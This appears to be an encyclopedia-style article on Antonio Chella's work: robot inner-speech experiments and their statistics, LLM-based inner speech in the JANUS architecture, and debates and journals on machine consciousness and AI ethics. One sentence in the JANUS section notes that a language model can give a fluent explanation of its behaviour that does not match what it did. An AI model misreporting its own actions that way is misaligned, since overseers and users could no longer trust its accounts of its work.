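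The researchers wrote this dialogue in advance and tied each line to an event on the tablet, so every participant would hear the same response to the same action. The study therefore tests how hearing a robot talk to itself affects people, not how well the full architecture finds useful thoughts.

Participants filled in questionnaires before the session and again 15 days after the first set. The table gives the average scores Pipitone and colleagues reported. The last column gives the probability that the two groups' changes in score would differ by at least as much as they did if inner speech made no difference.

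| Measure | With inner speech (33 people) | Without (18 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.58 to 74.48 | 67.78 to 76.41 | 0.94 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.67 to 3.28 | 2.78 to 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Animacy, or seeming alive (1–5) | 3.20 to 3.76 | 3.46 to 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.07 to 4.29 | 4.03 to 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 to 4.18 | 4.16 to 4.02 | 0.04 |
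| Perceived safety (1–5) | 3.91 to 3.97 | 3.98 to 3.98 | 0.81 |

Trust rose by almost the same amount in both groups, so inner speech made no detectable difference to it. Pipitone and colleagues suggested that the novelty of meeting a robot may have hidden any smaller effect, and that a table-setting task carries too little risk to test trust. How much participants talked to themselves in daily life made no difference either.

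The control group was essential. A preliminary report by Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2021), *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation*, used data from 27 people, all of whom had heard the robot's inner speech. Their trust had risen. The researchers suggested in the abstract that inner speech was influencing trust, but cautioned in the conclusion that simply interacting with the robot might explain the change. The full study supports that warning.

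The measured gains in animacy and perceived intelligence are weak evidence of an effect. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but many in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire. Those who stayed were about five years younger on average than the other group, and 13 of the 18 were men, compared with 16 of 33. They also started with higher scores on both measures, so their scores had less room to rise. With six measures, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and neither result meets that threshold.

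Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. The robot with inner speech said more, used a friendlier tone and made ironic remarks. A talkative robot that addressed all its jokes to the participant might have seemed just as lively.

### Inner speech from language models

The group's newer robots no longer use prewritten lines. In *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance*, Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2025) used a large language model to generate what a Pepper robot says to itself and to the user. The robot looks up dishes, allergens and users' dietary needs in a database. A logic program plans meals by searching for combinations of dishes that come within 10% of the user's nutritional targets.

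In this design, inner speech checks whether a request contains everything the robot needs. If someone asks to register a new user but gives only a name, the robot notes what is missing and asks for it. Belcamino and colleagues compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The inner speech step took about one second on average. A complete answer about a dish took 5.6 seconds and a meal plan took 13.9 seconds, which is slow for a conversation.

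Belcamino and colleagues tested whether people could follow the robot's inner speech by giving 14 participants written samples of it. Participants had to work out from the samples alone what the user wanted and what the robot was going to do. They scored an average of 2.81 out of 3. The lowest-scoring sample, which averaged 2.00, came from a conversation in which the user changed the subject when the robot asked for missing details.

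This is good evidence that the text is understandable. According to the abstract, the approach also strengthens trust, but the study did not measure trust, and the earlier controlled study found no effect of inner speech on it. Participants only read the samples and did not talk to the robot.

Chella also co-wrote the follow-up, *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction* (Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues, 2026), which introduced an architecture called JANUS and added a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. In JANUS, inner speech is mainly an internal check, and the user need not hear it. A separate module writes the reply from the information the robot has retrieved, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation of its behaviour that does not match what it did.

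Belcamino and colleagues tested each module on its own, but did not test the whole system in live conversations. In all 40 test requests, the inner speech module correctly determined whether the robot had enough information to go ahead. People who rated samples of the text found the inner speech less clear than the replies (3.89 against 4.53 out of 5) and less helpful for understanding the system's behaviour (3.61 against 4.37). These ratings support giving users the reply and keeping the inner speech inside the system. They also weaken the original case for having a robot think aloud, at least where a clear explanation is available.

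### Function and impressions

Chella has also worked on a robot for people who cannot move or speak. In *Reaching and Grasping a Glass of Water by Locked-In ALS Patients*, Spataro, Chella and colleagues (2017) had four patients and four healthy volunteers control a NAO humanoid through a cap that records brain signals. Commands flashed on a screen, and the system detected the brain's response when the command the person wanted lit up. The robot then fetched or handed over the glass by itself. Three of the four patients and all the volunteers succeeded. The sample is tiny, but success was easy to judge, and three of the patients took part at home.

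CiceRobot's months in Agrigento also tested whether its software worked. If the perception loop had failed, the robot would have lost its position in a hall full of people, whatever they thought of it. The table-setting study had a control group, but its robot worked from prepared lines on a simulated table, so very little could go wrong. The study measured students' impressions, and people can find a robot lively and intelligent when its software is doing almost nothing. A trial of the full inner speech architecture in a working museum, with only some visitors able to hear the robot's self-talk, could test both the software and its effect on people. Researchers could count the robot's mistakes and see whether visitors who heard the self-talk noticed them sooner.

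## Workshops, journals and public statements on machine consciousness

In November 2005, Chella and the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti held the International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness in Agrigento, the Sicilian town where CiceRobot had guided museum visitors earlier that year. According to Manzotti's *CV*, he earned a doctorate in robotics at Genoa in 2000 and a philosophy degree there in 2004.

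The two men then edited *Artificial Consciousness* (2007), a book of fifteen chapters on subjects from attention and touch to quantum field theory. It includes extended and revised versions of the workshop papers, according to the listing for Chella's 2013 second edition.

### How other researchers received the book

Nine researchers reviewed the book together in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Each chapter had a single reviewer, so each verdict is one person's opinion. Most of the nine worked on the subject themselves, and two, Igor Aleksander and Tom Ziemke, had chapters in the book.

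Chella's own chapter got one of the harshest reviews. He had written that new robots should pay attention to what matters around them, choose their own goals and decide how to reach them, and that they must therefore show some form of artificial consciousness. The reviewer replied that the Lego robots in first-year university courses already do these things when they find their way through an unfamiliar maze. The reviewer also thought "perception loop" would do for what the chapter called CiceRobot's "conscious perception loop". The engineering seemed competent to the reviewer, who objected that describing a robot in loaded philosophical terms does not give it the properties those terms name.

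The point about the loop is hard to answer, because comparing a predicted image with a real one works the same way whichever name is used. The comparison with Lego robots is less fair, because a student sets the Lego robot's goal in advance and a maze is much simpler than a hall full of visitors. Still, Chella had not shown that a robot meeting his whole description would need experience as well as attention and planning.

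Reviewers made similar complaints about other chapters whose proposed marks of consciousness also fitted machines that hardly anyone considers conscious. John Taylor proposed a model of attention in which the brain predicts its next input, and linked this prediction to the sense of owning one's perceptions. His reviewer called the model a very good place to start but could not see why a complex thermostat couldn't implement it. Ricardo Sanz and colleagues described a conscious controller for machinery. Their reviewer found it almost identical to a standard 1991 design for a logic-based agent, whose designer had never called it conscious.

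Manzotti claimed that the problem of experience disappears if people stop believing that the world is made of separate things and see it as made of processes, some of which are identical to experience. His reviewer replied that philosophers have to argue for such a step, since nobody could settle the abortion debate by asking one side to drop its belief. The reviewer added that if there are no separate individuals, Manzotti could not have written the chapter. This second objection is weaker, because a storm is a process and can still knock down a tree, so a person who is a process could presumably write a chapter.

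The warmest praise went to Peter Farleigh's closing chapter, which criticized an assumption behind the whole field. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that two systems have the same experiences if their parts affect one another in the same abstract pattern, whether they are made of neurons or silicon. Farleigh imagined cutting the nerve from a person's finger and replacing the link with an outside device that stimulates the nerve at exactly the right moments. If the person shuts the finger in a door, it still hurts, but the device, not the injury, causes the pain.

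Farleigh then imagined cutting every link in a brain and having outside devices fire each neuron when it would have fired anyway. If this brain still has experiences, the connections between its parts do not seem to matter, although under the theory they are what matters. If it has none, experience has disappeared even though every neuron fires as before. A defender of Chalmers can accept the second answer because the neurons no longer affect one another. The reviewer thought the chapter ingenious but doubted that it would worry people in the field much.

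### The first journal

Chella's next project was a journal, which Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)* (2008) announced that October, with Chella as editor-in-chief and World Scientific as publisher. The journal was meant to bring together research scattered across many unrelated journals. Because the subject was still highly controversial, each issue would mix provocative theories with testable models. The fuller statement, which the researcher Raúl Arrabales posted in *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, gives three reasons for the research, only the second of which depends on settling what consciousness is: to build humanlike machines, to understand consciousness, and to design more efficient control systems.

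The first issue came out in June 2009. Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* lists eleven papers by eighteen authors, including Bernard Baars, who originated global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Chella and Manzotti contributed a "manifesto for robotics", and Chella reviewed a book by Aleksander, who also had a paper in the issue.

Six of the eighteen authors, including Chella and Manzotti, had also written for the 2007 book. The issue is good evidence that there were enough researchers to support a journal and that many of them already knew one another. It doesn't establish whether they were right about consciousness, and in so small a field, authors and referees are likely to share assumptions that an outsider would question.

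The journal also printed objections to its own subject. The third issue, in June 2010, centred on "An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness" by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher. According to the abstract in *Third Issue of the IJMC* (2010), Sloman thought that researchers who discuss consciousness should study many kinds of mind, natural and artificial, rather than only adult human minds. They should ask what each mind has to do in its surroundings, which designs could do it, and how the requirements and designs are related. He thought that anyone who tried to explain consciousness, vision or emotion outside this context would end up confused.

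Sloman objected to treating consciousness as a topic that researchers can study by itself, though he did not say that conscious machines are impossible. A bat, a toddler and a museum robot have to solve different problems, so asking which of them is conscious may be less useful than finding out what each can do and how.

Sloman also proposed a new test for theories of the human mind. Some people think consciousness will always be a mystery, some think it is a physical process, and others think the question makes no sense. Sloman wanted a single design for a learning system that could grow up to hold any of these views. He wrote that no design so far came close, which would include the Palermo architecture. A robot programmed to say "I have experiences" would not pass. A robot would have to arrive at the puzzle itself, and another robot of the same design would have to be able to reject it.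 A system could still pass without feeling anything, so the test bears on why people have beliefs about consciousness more than on whether those beliefs are true.

Twelve commentaries followed. Aleksander called his "Does Sloman Criticise Sloman?" and Elizabeth Irvine called hers "How Alternative Is the Alternative?" Both titles suggest doubts about how far Sloman had moved away from the subject. Taylor's title, "There Is More Than AI Beneath the Surface of Consciousness", suggests a different worry, that designing systems would not be enough. Sloman's 42-page response was more than twice as long as his original paper.

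### The new series and its editor

The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* stopped publication in 2014 after its sixth volume. World Scientific resumed it in 2020 with volume 7, under the title *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. Chella was again editor-in-chief, and Manzotti was executive editor from 2019, according to his CV.

The stated aims of the new series are close to the two aims Chella gave the field in his 2024 lecture. But he wanted robots with both experiential and functional consciousness, while World Scientific, in its *Aims & Scope*, asks only for work towards "functional consciousness", which covers abilities such as monitoring oneself or making information available throughout a system. This is a more practical basis for a journal, because referees can check whether a robot monitors itself but have no accepted way to check whether it feels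 anything.

The new title also made room for a question that barely existed in 2009. The March 2024 issue, listed in World Scientific's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* (2024), opens with a paper called "Is GPT-4 Conscious?". In 2025 the journal was also inviting papers for a *Special Issue on Phenomenology, 4E Cognition, and the Frontiers of Artificial Consciousness*. (The four Es stand for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, and researchers in this tradition hold that thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain.)

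The sources disagree about who edits the journal now. The journal's home page, World Scientific's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, named Chella as editor in a version that appears to date from about May 2024. On 2 August 2025, a first-person post on the Bluesky feed of Ryota Kanai (2025), who runs the Japanese company Araya, said its writer had become editor-in-chief. The University of Palermo still gave Chella that title in October. World Scientific's *Editorial Board* also gave it to him in mid-November and listed Kanai as an ordinary board member.

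Kanai is probably the editor, since people rarely announce an appointment they do not have, while institutions are often slow to update their web pages. If so, Chella edited all of the first series and about five years of the second. The November list also shows that two of the nine reviewers of the 2007 book, Selmer Bringsjord and Ron Chrisley, had joined Chalmers on the journal's advisory board. Chella had therefore brought in people who did not share his views.

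### The BICA Society and the Tucson workshop

Chella also helped to found the BICA Society, whose members work on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, which are designs for artificial minds that borrow from living ones. His biography from Queen Mary University of London lists him as a co-founder and board member of the society, and as an associate editor of the journal *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*. The society later gave him its James S. Albus Medal, according to the University of Palermo. The medal is a sign of his colleagues' respect, but it is not independent recognition, because he co-founded the society that awarded it.

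Chella planned a workshop with Manzotti and the cognitive scientist Pietro Perconti for 13 April 2020 at the Science of Consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. The conference programme, *Artificial Consciousness* (2020), billed it as a fight between three perspectives, with the audience voting for a winner.

Chella was to argue that artificial consciousness is a problem for computing and robotics, and that an AI system may one day have some form of experience. Perconti expected AI to reproduce particular conscious abilities, much as a prosthesis replaces a limb, without ever becoming an artificial person. Manzotti held that consciousness is not inside a head or a machine, so it makes no sense to talk of a conscious AI system.

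Chella's main thesis was that the arguments people use to deny experience to machines would also deny it to humans. Anyone who says that a robot is only circuits following physical laws has to explain why a brain, which is only cells following physical laws, is different. This is a fair demand for consistency, but it gives no positive reason to think that any robot has experiences. For humans, each person has at least their own experience as evidence.

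### Could a machine be conscious?

Three months later, Manzotti and Chella published an answer, *Conscious Machines* (2020), in their own journal. They wrote that software cannot become conscious but saw no reason why artificial machines could not produce consciousness.

Manzotti and Chella argued that software is a description that helps people arrange the very large number of tiny switches inside a computer. They drew a comparison with the quipu, the knotted ropes that Inca accountants used for arithmetic. The ropes did not become a different kind of thing when someone calculated with them, and they saw no reason why the switches in a computer would.

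The comparison leaves out the pattern of causes that a program sets up among the switches. Running a program changes which switches open and close, and in what order, and Manzotti and Chella themselves wrote that software rearranges a processor's physical structure. On Chalmers's principle, this pattern is what matters for experience, and it is as physical as the switches. Baars and Stan Franklin had defended a similar view in the journal's first issue, in a paper whose title begins "Consciousness Is Computational".

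Manzotti and Chella's second argument also applies to hardware. They argued that an electronic gate, like every other part, does the same thing in a conscious machine as in any other, and they extended this point to the machine as a whole. Consciousness would therefore make no difference to what the machine does, so they concluded that it is probably not a property of the machine.

The weak step is the inference from the parts to the whole. A calculator can add even though no single gate in it can. Manzotti and Chella could reply that an engineer can work out from the circuit diagram that the calculator adds, while nobody can work out from a diagram that a machine feels pain. That difference is real, but it shows only that nobody yet knows how to explain experience, not that a machine cannot have it.

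They accepted that their reasoning also rules out conscious brains, and called this a reasonable conclusion. In their view, brains and machines may be ingredients in consciousness without being conscious themselves, and they suggested speaking of "achieving consciousness through machines". This makes the paper easier to reconcile with Chella's position in Tucson, because a robot that acts in the world might help produce experience even if its program could not do so alone. But they also called the computational approach circular, and it is hard to see how Chella could hold that view and still describe artificial consciousness as a computational problem.

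Much of the paper is about other theories. Manzotti and Chella found no evidence that only living things can be conscious or that neurons have special powers. They were equally critical of theories that base the mind on the body. People do not say that a washing machine has a body, even though it is a physical object, because they reserve the word for something that belongs to an agent. Explaining agents by their bodies is therefore circular.

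They also rejected Seth's advice to explain the various properties of consciousness first and worry less about why it exists. More precise measurements of the sun's position, they wrote, would never have led anyone to put the sun at the centre. But Johannes Kepler, who already believed the sun was at the centre, needed Tycho Brahe's precise measurements of Mars to discover that planets move in ellipses. Research on consciousness may also need both new ideas and precise measurements.

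### Ethics and risk

In *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) considered whether consciousness could make AI more ethical. He hypothesized that an AI system with some form of artificial consciousness may, in principle, act as a moral agent, one that can bear responsibility for its actions. He called the hypothesis debatable and described the views of two opponents. Robert Wortham regards moral agency as a human attribute but holds that simple, transparent robots can have some of its features, such as selecting actions. Joanna Bryson thinks building an artificial moral agent might be possible but is neither necessary nor desirable. Wortham was also one of the article's two peer reviewers.

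Chella bases his argument on designs by other researchers. Ronald Arkin proposed robots that check each action against rules such as the Geneva Convention before carrying it out. Chella objected that such rules may be hard for a machine to interpret in practice. He saw more promise in a design by Wendell Wallach and colleagues that uses a global workspace. Several processes assess a situation at once, one by duties, another by consequences, and another by past experience. They compete for the workspace, and the winner determines the action. This makes the robot more flexible, but the competition itself does not ensure that the best moral reason wins.

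The philosopher Neil Levy argued that people are responsible for an action only when their global workspace is fully working, which would excuse some of what they do in altered states of consciousness. Chella extended the idea to machines. His example was a simulation by Paul Bello and Will Bridewell in which a program called ARCADIA drives a car that hits a pedestrian. In one version, the program is attending to the middle of the road when the pedestrian steps out from the left, and Bello and Bridewell concluded that it did not cause the accident voluntarily. In the other, it attends to the pedestrian and steers to keep the pedestrian centred, and they held it responsible because it had committed all its resources to the action.

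The distinction is useful to anyone investigating a crash, but it concerns where the program directed its attention and doesn't show that the program experienced anything. Manzotti and Chella had made much the same complaint about global workspace theory in 2018.

The article's case studies use "consciousness" in several senses, which makes its central question harder to answer. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, for example, define "cognitive consciousness" by what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything, and measure it with a score called Lambda. In the Italian version, published in Agendadigitale.eu's *Speciale*, Chella distinguished consciousness as experience from consciousness as function before turning to the cases. Most of his examples require only consciousness as function. Alan Winfield's robot, which can step between a person and a ditch, does this by simulating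 what will happen next, which doesn't require feelings.

Chella and his colleagues had people set a table with a robot in a scenario about a nursing home for people with dementia. Preliminary results suggested that hearing the robot's inner speech made users more aware of the residents' needs. If this holds up, the robot helped people act more thoughtfully, which is valuable whether or not the robot is a moral agent.

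Feelings matter most in the research on empathy. Minoru Asada modelled the nervous system's response to pain in a robot so that it might come to share the distress of others. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on artificial consciousness research until 2050 because a conscious machine might suffer. Asada's approach shows why this worry is serious, since a robot would have to feel pain itself to really share anyone else's. If its pain is only a signal in its software, it neither suffers nor shares pain, but if it does feel pain, its builders have made something that can be hurt.

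Chella reported Metzinger's proposal without saying whether he supported it. He then described a possible solution that Metzinger, Shimon Edelman and a colleague had debated, in which a conscious system would limit its suffering through states like those of Buddhist meditation. Nobody has built such a system, and designers would need to know what produces suffering before they could be sure of leaving it out.

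In other settings Chella has been less cautious about artificial feelings. Chella and Wendland's German podcast interview *Wir müssen Maschinen bauen, die Gefühle haben* (2020) has a title that means "We must build machines that have feelings". He ends his article on ethics by leaving open whether AI can be a moral agent and whether it would need consciousness to behave ethically. He took up the second question again in 2024 at a conference on AI agents in Rome, in *Is Artificial Consciousness the Missing Ingredient for Ethical AI?*. The title of his latest book, *Può un robot emozionarsi?*, means "Can a robot feel emotion?". In his review for Doppiozero, Manzotti treated whether anything that speaks must also think as the book's central question. Language models have made that question far more pressing than it was when the two men met in Agrigento in 2005.
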